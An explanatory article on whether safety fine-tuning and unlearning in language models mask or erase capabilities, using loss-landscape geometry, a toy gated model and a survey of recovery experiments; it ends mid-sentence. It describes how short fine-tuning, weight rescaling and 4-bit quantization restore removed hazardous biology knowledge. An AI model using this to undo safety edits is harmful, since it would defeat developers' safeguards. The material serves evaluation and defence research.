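# Loss landscape geometry as a test of whether a safety edit is shallow or deep

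## Safety edits, masked capabilities and the loss landscape

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict text from a huge, loosely filtered collection. Some of those abilities are unwelcome. For example, the model may be able to explain how to attack a computer network, recite private details about real people or reproduce copyrighted books. Filtering the collection and pretraining again would usually be too expensive, so developers instead adjust the finished model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs. A safety edit is any such adjustment meant to stop a behaviour or remove knowledge.

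A successful safety edit stops the model from giving the unwanted answer, either by masking the capability or by erasing it. Masking is a shallow edit, in which the weights still hold the capability but the model does not express it. Erasure is a deep edit that removes the capability from the weights, so the model would have to learn it again. Ordinary questioning often cannot distinguish the two, because the model fails to answer in both cases. The difference matters to anyone who publishes a model's weights, since a short round of further training may restore a masked capability. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of masking in the weights, by measuring how far an edit moved them and how the model's error changes between and around the original and edited versions.

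### Safety fine-tuning and unlearning

Safety fine-tuning is extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it produces its own responses and learns to produce more of the kind people would rate highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the rating step and trains on pairs of better and worse responses. These methods all reward good responses, but none has a term that penalizes the weights for still holding dangerous knowledge, so masking that knowledge is enough to satisfy them.

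Unlearning has a more ambitious aim. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define it as eliminating the influence of chosen targets, together with the associated capabilities, while preserving performance on everything else. It needs two datasets. The forget set holds the data whose influence the method should remove, and the retain set holds data on which the model should stay as good as before. Most methods then look for weights $\theta$ that solve

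$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta \mid D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the standard training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the data.

Methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\ell_f$. Gradient ascent uses the standard loss with its sign flipped, so minimizing $\ell_f$ makes predictions on the forget set worse. It has no built-in stopping point and can produce a collapsed model, which fails at everything. Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces this danger by treating the forget examples as the rejected half of a DPO pair. Other methods train the model to give a fixed reply such as "I don't know", or scramble its internal activations on hazardous text.

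The forget set also represents different things in different requests. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that a privacy request concerns particular examples, while a request to remove bioweapons knowledge concerns a whole concept, of which the forget set is only a sample. They call removing particular examples "untraining", which ideally leaves the model as if it had never seen those examples. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a concept, which ideally leaves the model as if it had never seen any example of that concept. A model trained without the forget set serves as a reference model because it shows how a model behaves when it has never seen that data.

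### Signs of masking

There is a fair amount of evidence that current safety edits mostly mask capabilities. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe three things fine-tuning might do to an unwanted capability: add a small transformation on top of it, delete it, or amplify another capability in its place. In their small, controlled models, they mostly found the added transformation, which they call a wrapper.

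Studies of language models also suggest that unlearning can suppress knowledge without removing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested models that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors. When asked for an author's name, an unlearned model usually failed to give it. When given the opening words of the answer sentence, with only the name left to fill in, it produced the correct name at a rate of about 0.9. The edit had suppressed the form of the answer more than its content. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's internal activations before and after unlearning and finds them nearly unchanged until the last third of the layers. This is weaker evidence, since similar activations do not prove that the model retains a particular fact.

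The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places a middle level between masking and erasure, where the edit has weakened the knowledge but not fully removed it. The survey uses the term "true forgetting" only for a model that withstands even an attacker with full access to the weights.

### Three claims in the word "deep"

People who call an edit deep may be claiming any of three things.

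One is resistance, meaning that the capability is hard to bring back. The usual test is relearning, which means training the edited model further to see whether the capability returns. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) calls forgetting reversible if relearning almost restores the original performance on the forget set, and irreversible if a large drop remains. It also separates catastrophic forgetting, which damages the retained abilities as well, from the non-catastrophic kind. The ideal edit is both irreversible and non-catastrophic, since forgetting may well be irreversible in a model that has collapsed and is no longer useful.

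Another possibility is a change of mechanism, in which the model computes its answers differently. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) make this precise in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by altering one attribute of the input at a time. If an image classifier's loss does not rise when the experimenter swaps the background, the classifier is invariant to background. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of alterations. A classifier that recognizes boats by their shape therefore differs in mechanism from one that recognizes them by the surrounding water, even if both score equally well on ordinary photographs.

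The last is absence: the information is no longer in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, treated as a random variable, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

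$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. In other words, had the true date been 1949, the edited weights would not be predictably different.

Each of these claims can hold without the others. Evaluators worry most about a model that resists relearning but still contains the knowledge. Some methods are designed to make fine-tuning slower or harder, and Deeb and Roger note that these methods confound any test based on relearning time. A hypothetical edit could also hide hazardous knowledge behind a secret password. An attacker without the password might train the model for a long time and recover nothing, even though all of the knowledge is still there.

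*UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with a reference model under the same short relearning attack. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, every unlearned model regained less of the forgotten class than the reference model did, even though the reference model had never seen that class. The unlearned models can hardly have retained less of the class than a model that never saw it, so something else must have slowed their relearning. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, every unlearned model regained more than the reference. These figures come from single runs, but they are enough to show that relearning can be slow for reasons other than the absence of the forgotten class.

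A model that never saw a date can still learn it quickly from anyone who supplies it, so the absence of a fact does not guarantee that a model will resist learning it. This is why Deeb and Roger's attacker trains the model on some of the removed facts and tests it on others. The procedure recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for the methods they tried on knowledge from pretraining. Facts that can be guessed cause a related problem. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that a reference model may answer some forget-set questions correctly because it generalizes from other data. Such a model has the ability to answer those questions even though the forget set did not influence it.

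The mechanism a model uses is also separate from the information it holds. Two models whose training data differ only in one date may recall dates in exactly the same way and still differ in whether they hold that date. Conversely, a classifier that has switched from using backgrounds to using shapes may keep plenty of information about backgrounds that no longer affects its answers.

Rescaling a network's weights can change its resistance to fine-tuning without changing what it computes. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 leaves every output the same. But ordinary fine-tuning may become slow or unstable, because the two layers now respond to training at very different rates. An attacker who noticed the rescaling could quickly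 reverse it, so resistance depends on who is attacking and how.

Another established use of "shallow" comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call alignment shallow when it changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few output tokens (words or pieces of words), and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still uses the term this way. This sense describes how far into a response the change extends, whereas masking and erasure concern what remains in the weights, so an edit that affects every token of a response could still be a mask.

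### The loss landscape

The geometric measurements are all based on the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting a model's loss against its weights. Each setting of the weights is a point $\theta$ in a space with one dimension per weight, and the height of the surface at that point is the loss $L(D;\theta)$ on a chosen dataset $D$. A basin is a connected region of the landscape where the loss stays low.

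An edit moves the model from its original weights $\theta_0$ to new weights $\theta_u$. The weight distance is the length of that move, $\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2$. The straight path between the two models consists of the blends

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

each of which is a working set of weights that researchers can load and test. There is no loss barrier on the path if, for every $t$,

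$$L(D;\theta(t)) \le (1-t)\,L(D;\theta_0) + t\,L(D;\theta_u).$$

Two models have linear mode connectivity if no blend of their weights has a higher loss than the same proportional mix of their individual losses. A rise above that level is called a barrier.

The gradient and the Hessian describe the loss landscape near a single model. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change as the weights move. Where its values are large, the landscape is sharply curved, and a small movement of the weights can change the loss a great deal.

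### One landscape for every dataset

A model has a different loss landscape for each dataset, and a safety edit is intended to affect these landscapes differently. Whether the original and edited models share a basin therefore depends on which dataset is used to measure the loss. In a hypothetical example, the original model has a loss of 1.0 on the retain set, the edited model has 1.1, and no interpolation between their weights exceeds 1.1, so the two models share a basin for that dataset. On the forget set, the original model has a loss of 0.5 and the edited model has 6.0, so the original is in a basin and the edited model is far above it.

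Barriers also need careful interpretation. In this example the forget-set loss climbs steeply along the path, but a steady climb is not a barrier, because the definition already allows for the difference between the endpoints. The sign of a barrier can also depend on the data. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, study paths between two unlearned models and treat retain and forget data as two distinct landscapes. A barrier is a rise in loss on the retain set but a drop on the forget set, where lower loss means that a model on the path has recovered some of what both endpoints had forgotten. They also found unlearned models that shared a basin by their retain and forget scores but differed widely on a measure of privacy leakage, which neither score captured.

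The term "forget loss" can refer to two different quantities. One is the loss $\ell_f$ in the unlearning objective, which is low when unlearning succeeds. Many papers also use the term for the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, which is high when unlearning succeeds. A statement that an edited model is in a flat region of the forget loss could refer to either.

Safety fine-tuning often has no forget set, so researchers use another measure of harmful behaviour as the height of the landscape. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) plot the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse as they shift its weights. They find that this safety landscape has a different shape from that of the same model's general capabilities.

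### The hypothesis under test

The geometric diagnostics are based on the idea that masking a capability leaves the edited model close to its original solution, connected to it, or in an unstable position beside it. Relearning usually takes few steps and moves the weights only a little, so if it brings a capability back, weights that express the capability were probably nearby, with no serious obstacle in between.

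Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues test closeness and connection in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough that they could also train reference models. They suggest that unlearned models are easy to restore when the edit did not move them far enough from the original. The two measurements do not always agree, since a method that deliberately builds a loss barrier resisted relearning less well than methods that push the weights far away. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) address precarious placement in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. They treat relearning as a small push to the weights in the worst possible direction, and try to train models whose forgetting survives it.

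Even if masking does leave such traces, their absence need not mean erasure. Weight distance is the clearest example, because it involves no dataset. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights far without changing any output. Random damage also moves them far. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) object to distance as a predictor for the second reason. A collapsed model also lies far from the original, so an edit that has merely wrecked the model can look like robust unlearning. They argue that which weights moved, and whether those weights served the forget set or the retain set, matters more than how far they moved.

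## A small model in which masking and erasing can be compared

A model with only 101 weights is small enough to work out the main geometric measurements by hand. It is an illustration and gives no evidence about how edits to language models behave. But we know for certain which edit masks and which erases, so we can easily see what each measurement would detect.

The model stores 100 facts. Each fact $i$ has its own weight $a_i$, which can be thought of as the fact's strength, and one shared weight $g$ acts as a gate on all of them. When asked for fact $i$, the model outputs $g a_i$, and the correct output is always 1. The loss is half the mean squared error:

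$$L(g, a) = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{100}(g a_i - 1)^2.$$

The original model has $g = 1$ and every $a_i = 1$, so its loss is zero. Masking sets the gate to 0 and leaves the strengths unchanged. Erasing sets all 100 strengths to 0 and leaves the gate at 1. Either way, the model outputs 0 for every fact and has a loss of 0.5, so no one could tell the two edited models apart by questioning them.

The masked and erased models differ in the information they hold. Suppose that a coin toss had decided whether the correct output for each fact was $+1$ or $-1$, and that training had set each $a_i$ to match. After masking, the signs of the strengths still reveal every answer, so by the definition that Deeb and Roger use, the model retains one bit of information about each fact. After erasing, the weights don't depend on the coin tosses, so the model retains none. The calculations below set every answer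 to 1 because this makes them easier to follow, but coin-toss answers would give the same results.

### Barrier, distance and sharpness

The straight path to the masked model lowers the gate to $1-t$ after a fraction $t$ of the distance and leaves the strengths at 1. The path to the erased model lowers the strengths to $1-t$ and leaves the gate at 1. The output is $1-t$ in both cases, so the loss is $t^2/2$. A barrier would require a loss above $t/2$, the linear interpolation between the losses at the two endpoints. Since $t^2/2$ never exceeds $t/2$ on the path, neither path has a barrier. The two loss curves are identical, so a barrier test cannot distinguish the edits, and a completely erased model can still be linearly connected to the original.

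Halfway along the path between the two edited models, the gate and all the strengths are 0.5, so the output is 0.25 and the loss falls to about 0.28. Averaging two models that both fail restores part of the capability, because the masked model contributes intact facts and the erased model contributes an open gate. Cheng and Amiri count a drop of this kind as a barrier on the forget set. But the curve is symmetrical, so it does not show which endpoint still holds the facts.

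The two edits do differ in weight distance. Masking moves one weight by 1, a distance of 1, while erasing moves 100 weights by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{100} = 10$.

So does sharpness. Neither edited model is at a minimum of the loss, so the effect of a small movement depends mainly on the gradient, whose entries are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}(g a_i - 1)\,a_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = \frac{1}{100}(g a_i - 1)\,g.$$

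At the masked model, the gate's entry is $-1$ and all the others are 0, so the gradient has length 1. At the erased model, the gate's entry is 0 and each strength's entry is $-0.01$, so the gradient has length $\sqrt{100 \times 0.01^2} = 0.1$. The best movement of length 0.1 lowers the masked model's loss from 0.5 to about 0.405, but the erased model's only to about 0.49. The masked model is therefore closer to its old solution, and a small movement recovers more of it than in the erased model, as the hypothesis behind the diagnostics predicts.

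### Relearning one fact

Now suppose that an attacker trains the edited model on fact 1 alone, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(g a_1 - 1)^2$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two weights involved change as follows:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = (1 - g a_1)\,a_1, \qquad \frac{da_1}{dt} = (1 - g a_1)\,g.$$

Here $t$ is training time. Multiplying the gate's equation by $2g$ and the strength's equation by $2a_1$ gives both the same right-hand side. So $g^2$ and $a_1^2$ change at the same rate, and $g^2 - a_1^2$ stays constant throughout training.

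That constant determines where training ends. The masked model starts with $g = 0$ and $a_1 = 1$, so the constant is $-1$. Training stops when $g a_1 = 1$. Substituting $a_1 = 1/g$ gives

$$g^4 + g^2 - 1 = 0, \qquad g^2 = \frac{\sqrt{5} - 1}{2} \approx 0.618, \qquad g \approx 0.79.$$

The other 99 strengths stay at 1, so opening the gate brings those facts back to 0.79 of their old output. Their loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.02, although the attacker trained on none of them. For the erased model, the constant is $+1$, and the gate ends at about 1.27 and $a_1$ at about 0.79. The other 99 strengths stay at 0, so the output for those facts is still 0.

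The attacker could not have told the models apart by how fast fact 1 returns. Swapping $g$ and $a_1$ leaves the pair of equations unchanged and turns one starting point into the other. Fact 1 therefore recovers along the same curve in both models, and the difference appears only in the facts the attacker left out of training. This is a good reason to test on separate facts, as Deeb and Roger do. They also require that training on the first group of facts must not help with the test facts in a model that never learned either group. The small model meets this condition, since training on fact 1 does nothing for the others once their strengths are 0. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) makes a similar distinction for older neural networks, between recovery, which depends on the original learning, and generalization, which does not.

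The constant $g^2 - a_1^2$ is a simple case of a known conservation law. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that under gradient flow in a ReLU network, the squared length of each neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from almost the same toy model, with output $abx$, and proves a corresponding law for SwiGLU layers, which many current language models use. It also proves that ordinary layers with the smooth GELU or SiLU activations have no such law.

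Real training follows these laws only roughly. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) show that the error under stochastic gradient descent depends on the squares of the step sizes, and that weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, also shrinks the conserved difference. For a model with two scalar weights, they find that a simplified version of Adam, a widely used optimizer, conserves $|g| - |a_1|$ instead. With that optimizer, the masked model's gate would end at about 0.62, rather than the 0.79 it reaches under gradient flow. The erased facts stay at 0 in both cases.

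### A change of scale that reverses the rankings

The original model could have had a gate of 100 and strengths of 0.01, and every output would still be 1. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this kind of rescaling to argue against sharpness as an explanation of why networks generalize. Here too, rescaling changes the sharpness without changing the outputs, and it also changes distance.

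Masking now moves the gate from 100 to 0, a distance of 100. Erasing moves each strength by only 0.01, for a total distance of 0.1. The gradient norm, however, is larger after erasing. At the masked model, the slope along the gate is the average strength, so the norm is 0.01. At the erased model, the gate multiplies any change in a strength by 100 and averaging divides it by 100, so each strength has a slope of size 1 and the norm is 10.

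| | Masking, $g=1$, $a_i=1$ | Erasing, $g=1$, $a_i=1$ | Masking, $g=100$, $a_i=0.01$ | Erasing, $g=100$, $a_i=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Gradient norm at the edited model | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Output on the other 99 facts after retraining on fact 1 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Output on all facts after resetting only the gate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*The column headings give the weights before each edit. The last row describes the edited models without any retraining.*

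The rankings by distance and sharpness have both reversed, so the masked model now looks like the deep edit and the erased model like the shallow one, even though each edit does exactly what it did before.

The retraining attack also becomes much weaker. The masked model starts with $g = 0$ and $a_1 = 0.01$, so $g^2 - a_1^2$ is only $-0.0001$, and both weights end very close to 1. Training has in effect rebuilt fact 1 almost from nothing, while the gate has reached only a hundredth of its original value. The other 99 facts reach an output of only 0.01, so their loss falls from 0.5 to 0.49. An evaluator who looked only at the loss would probably conclude that the facts were gone.

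The masked model resists relearning, but it still contains every fact. Setting its gate back to 100 restores them all in full. An attacker can find this value without knowing it beforehand, by freezing the strengths and training only the gate on fact 1. No gate setting restores any of the facts in the erased model.

An older result about linear networks leads to a similar conclusion without any gate. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) study a network that learns two groups of associations, partly forgets them all, and then relearns one group. Earlier work had shown that if random noise in the weights caused the forgetting, the other group improves too. Stone and Jupp prove that if the weights instead shrink towards zero, relearning one group makes the other worse on average. They confirmed this in simulations with 100 inputs and two groups of 50 associations. Yet shrinking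 every weight by the same factor erases no information, because scaling the weights back up would restore the network perfectly. If untrained facts recover, that is strong evidence that the information survived, but if they don't, that is much weaker evidence that it was erased.

### Counterparts in real networks

The diagnostics can fail with a gate much smaller than 100, which is an extreme and arguably unrealistic choice. If the gate is $c$ and the strengths are $1/c$, masking moves the weights by $c$ and erasing moves them by $10/c$. The gradient norms are $1/c$ for masking and $c/10$ for erasing. The two edits tie on both measurements when $c = \sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and both rankings reverse when $c$ passes that value.

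Ordinary training would tend to produce the tie. If gradient flow trains the model on all 100 facts from weights near zero, $g^2$ stays almost equal to the sum of the squared strengths, as the law of Du and colleagues would suggest. The gate then ends near 3.2 and each strength near 0.32. Distance and gradient norm would not distinguish the mask from the erasure, although retraining on one fact would still bring the masked facts back to about 0.31 and leave the erased ones at 0.

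Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also allow rescaling. Their attention heads determine how much each token draws on the others. Each head depends on its query and key weight matrices only through their product. Multiplying the query matrix by $c$ and dividing the key matrix by $c$ therefore leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but it divides the query gradients by $c$ and multiplies the key gradients by $c$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that rescaling each head separately can put the heads in any order of gradient size, and that the same is true of the channels in a SwiGLU layer.

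This can have large practical effects. Kim took two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions and used gradients to choose 22 heads to remove from each. The selections differed in only four heads, but one pruned model had an accuracy of 50.92% and the other 94.84%. Kim ranked parts of a model, not safety edits, but an edited model's gradient norm depends on scale for the same reason.

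It is less clear how much this matters for a typical published model. In the eight public models Kim examined, the paired matrices were already close to balance, and multipliers between 0.837 and 1.077 would have equalized them. But some tools for compressing models routinely rescale neighbouring layers. Comparing raw distances or gradient norms from different models is riskier than comparing edits to the same copy of a model, which at least holds the scale fixed.

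The gate is a bigger simplification, since no single weight in a language model switches all of its facts on and off. The closest published experiment to this toy model is probably in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, where Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) study accidental forgetting during ordinary fine-tuning. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came from a part of the vocabulary that one group of the old biographies never used. Recall of that group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those biographies, and then slowly declined.

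Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift, shared by all the old facts, that pushes the model towards the new answers. When they subtracted this shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained, which came from changes specific to each fact.

They found something similar in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. Removing the strongest direction of change from the fine-tuning update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The shared shift resembles closing the gate, and the fact-specific changes resemble wearing down the strengths. But a single round of fine-tuning caused both in these models, so a real edit may well mask some of what a model knows and erase the rest.

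## Relearning as the standard for judging the diagnostics

In a model with only 101 weights, anyone can look inside after an edit and see whether the facts are still there. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, so a researcher who proposes a geometric sign of masking needs separate evidence about which edits masked a capability and which erased it. The best evidence comes from trying to bring the capability back. Weight distance has some value as a diagnostic only if models that moved a short way from the original usually recover easily and models that moved far do not.

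### Three kinds of further training

The main choice in designing a recovery experiment is the training text, because it determines what a rise in the score means. The most direct approach is to train on part of the forget set and score the model only on the rest. Another option is to train only on retain data, which should contain none of the forgotten facts, so anything that returns probably came from the weights. Unrelated text, such as encyclopedia articles, gives the model even less help. Training on it resembles a company adapting a published model with no wish to undo the edit.

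Capabilities have returned under all three. Siddiqui and colleagues saw this in image classifiers with retain data alone. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used retain data and real-world facts from outside the forget set, because an attacker may not have the forget data. One model had unlearned through NPO combined with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a model to withstand small changes to its weights, but its score on a measure of forgotten knowledge still rose from 15% to 58%. The paper's own method held up better. When the attacker trained on part of the forget set, little came back beyond the facts supplied.

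*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison. The researchers used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct, saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They then tried 11 ways of eliciting the knowledge, including prompts, changes to internal activations, and fine-tuning on biology papers or unrelated Wikipedia text.

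No fine-tuning run lasted more than 16 steps or used more than 128 examples, yet the best model from every method regained at least 10 percentage points on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Where the method had preserved the model's general abilities, the model regained more than 30 points. For six of the eight methods, a single training step restored over 25 points. Representation rerouting, the method with the best balance of forgetting and usefulness, had cut the score from 70% to 26%, and the strongest tampering attack raised it back to 66%.

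Fine-tuning also revealed more than prompting did. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt-based attacks. It did at least as well as private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. This is a good reason to prefer recovery experiments to prompt attacks when judging a geometric diagnostic.

But the type of training still matters. When Che and colleagues grouped attacks by which models they succeeded on, fine-tuning on unrelated text was grouped with some of the prompt attacks, while the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers differed from each other. A measurement that predicts recovery after one kind of training may therefore fail to predict it after another.

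### Testing on facts left out of training

Deeb and Roger used sets of independent facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They divided each dataset into five groups of 157 facts and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five. They then trained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the edit had to suppress the facts themselves and not just one way of phrasing them.

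Their figure of at least 88% for pretraining knowledge is a recovery rate: the edited model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing among four answers already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, while a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of about 36%. Counting only accuracy above chance, about 81% of the knowledge would have returned.

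Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, a method that scrambles internal activations on the forget set, until accuracy on retained knowledge had dropped to 25%, but relearning still recovered the forgotten years.

A dataset of invented people with random birthdays made it possible to check the test itself. The check first required a baseline score from a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. After training on four groups, such a model scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, not far above chance, so the training taught it almost nothing about the held-out birthdays.

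They also needed a model that definitely still held the facts. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, which therefore had to store them. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn the birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly brought it back to 83%. The test therefore detected a known mask in a real network, much like the closed gate in the toy model.

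The birthdays also produced an exception when Deeb and Roger let unlearning change the whole model. Two of their three methods had recovery rates below 35%, so accuracy must also have been below 35%, close to the result for the model that had never learned the birthdays. The model learned these facts in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas the facts that returned readily came from pretraining. Some unlearning benchmarks also use facts taught by fine-tuning, so a diagnostic that works on them may not work on knowledge from pretraining.

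### Comparing recovery with a reference model

A rise in the score means little until we know how much a model without the knowledge would have gained from the same training. Let $A(\theta)$ be the score on the forget-set questions after a fixed round of training that starts from weights $\theta$. The quantity of interest is the excess

$$E = A(\theta_u) - A(\theta_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\theta_u$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights of the edited and reference models. In the birthday experiment with the known mask, the excess is 83% minus 31.2%, or about 52 points. A large positive excess is good evidence of masking, while an excess near zero is only weak evidence of erasure.

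*UNO* makes this comparison as a ratio. It trains each unlearned image generator on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps and measures $p$, the share of generated images that a classifier assigns to the forgotten class. The score is

$$\frac{\lvert p_u^{\text{after}} - p_u^{\text{before}} \rvert}{\lvert p_{\text{ref}}^{\text{after}} - p_{\text{ref}}^{\text{before}} \rvert},$$

so a model that relearns exactly as fast as the reference scores 1. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, five of the six unlearned models scored between 0.26 and 0.32. On the faces of CelebA, the scores ran from 1.33 to 1.53. The method that gives the paper its name scored 0.27 on one dataset and 1.36 on the other.

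*UNO* concludes that resistance to relearning depends strongly on the dataset and can't be inferred from a model's behavior immediately after unlearning. It also treats the low MNIST scores as a sign of successful unlearning, although real absence of the unlearned information should produce a score near 1. Tests of a geometric diagnostic should therefore use several datasets, since the same unlearning method can look deep on one and shallow on another.

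The sixth MNIST model, edited by gradient ascent, had collapsed, so its score of 0.000 does not show that its erasure was the most thorough. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, it scored 612, compared with 21 for the original model.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found a more regular pattern in language models when it retrained Llama 2 models on forgotten facts about fictitious authors. The reference model regained the facts most slowly, followed by the model edited with the paper's own method. Models edited by gradient ascent, NPO or training to answer "I don't know" recovered rapidly. All the models were trained on the same forget set, so the reference model's curve shows roughly how much of the others' gain was new learning.

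### Language models that come closer to real absence

A proper reference model requires a second pretraining run, which few researchers can afford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and others of the same size on text from which they had removed documents that might teach hazardous biology. Their stronger filter used a keyword list and discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

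The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best edits to finished models withstood. That is also far more than the 16 steps in the experiments of Che and colleagues, although the models and training settings differ too much for an exact comparison.

The result for unrelated text is probably more useful here. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles internal activations on hazardous text, quickly lost their protection. The articles were not about the hazardous topics, so most of the hazardous knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights.

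Even these models are imperfect examples of absent knowledge. A keyword filter will miss some documents, and although the filtered models lacked the facts, they could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, worked at a smaller scale, where they could control exactly what data each model was trained on. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's outputs on both languages until their predictions were almost identical, which made the edit nearly perfect by any test of behaviour.

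When they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the edited model learned it much faster than the reference. They also trained a new model from random weights to imitate the same reference outputs. That model learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the forgotten skills were multiplication and division.

This is close to an ideal test case for geometric diagnostics, because the three models behave almost identically but differ in whether their weights ever held the forgotten ability. Any measurement that can detect masking should separate the edited bilingual model from the other two.

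Copying an edited model into fresh weights, a process called distillation, also works when no reference model exists to imitate. Lee and colleagues first unlearned with standard methods and then distilled the result into a randomly initialized model, which relearned much more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied. To save computation, they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

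$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for replacing the weights with noise. Larger values of $\alpha$ gave more resistance to relearning and took more computation to repair. At its strongest, the procedure matched the resistance of the reference model for 60–80% of the cost of training one.

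The evidence is weaker for ordinary pretrained models. On Gemma 2 2B, the procedure made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

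### Recovery without any training

Quantization can also bring knowledge back without any training. Developers often use it to reduce the memory a model needs, by rounding the model's weights to a small set of values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that unlearned models whose training had also protected their general usefulness kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding to 4 bits per weight raised that average to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits changed little.

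One test measured how closely a model could continue passages from the Harry Potter novels. The original model scored 99.8, and a version edited by gradient ascent with a penalty for changing its outputs on the retain set scored 13.0. Rounding the edited model's weights to 4 bits raised its score to 75.6, not far below the original model's 85.3 after the same rounding. A reference model retrained without the novels scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after. Rounding uses no text from the novels, so the edited model cannot have relearned the passages, which must have still been in its weights after the edit.

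Zhang and colleagues explain this by the small size of the edit. With $N$ bits, the gap between neighbouring rounded values is

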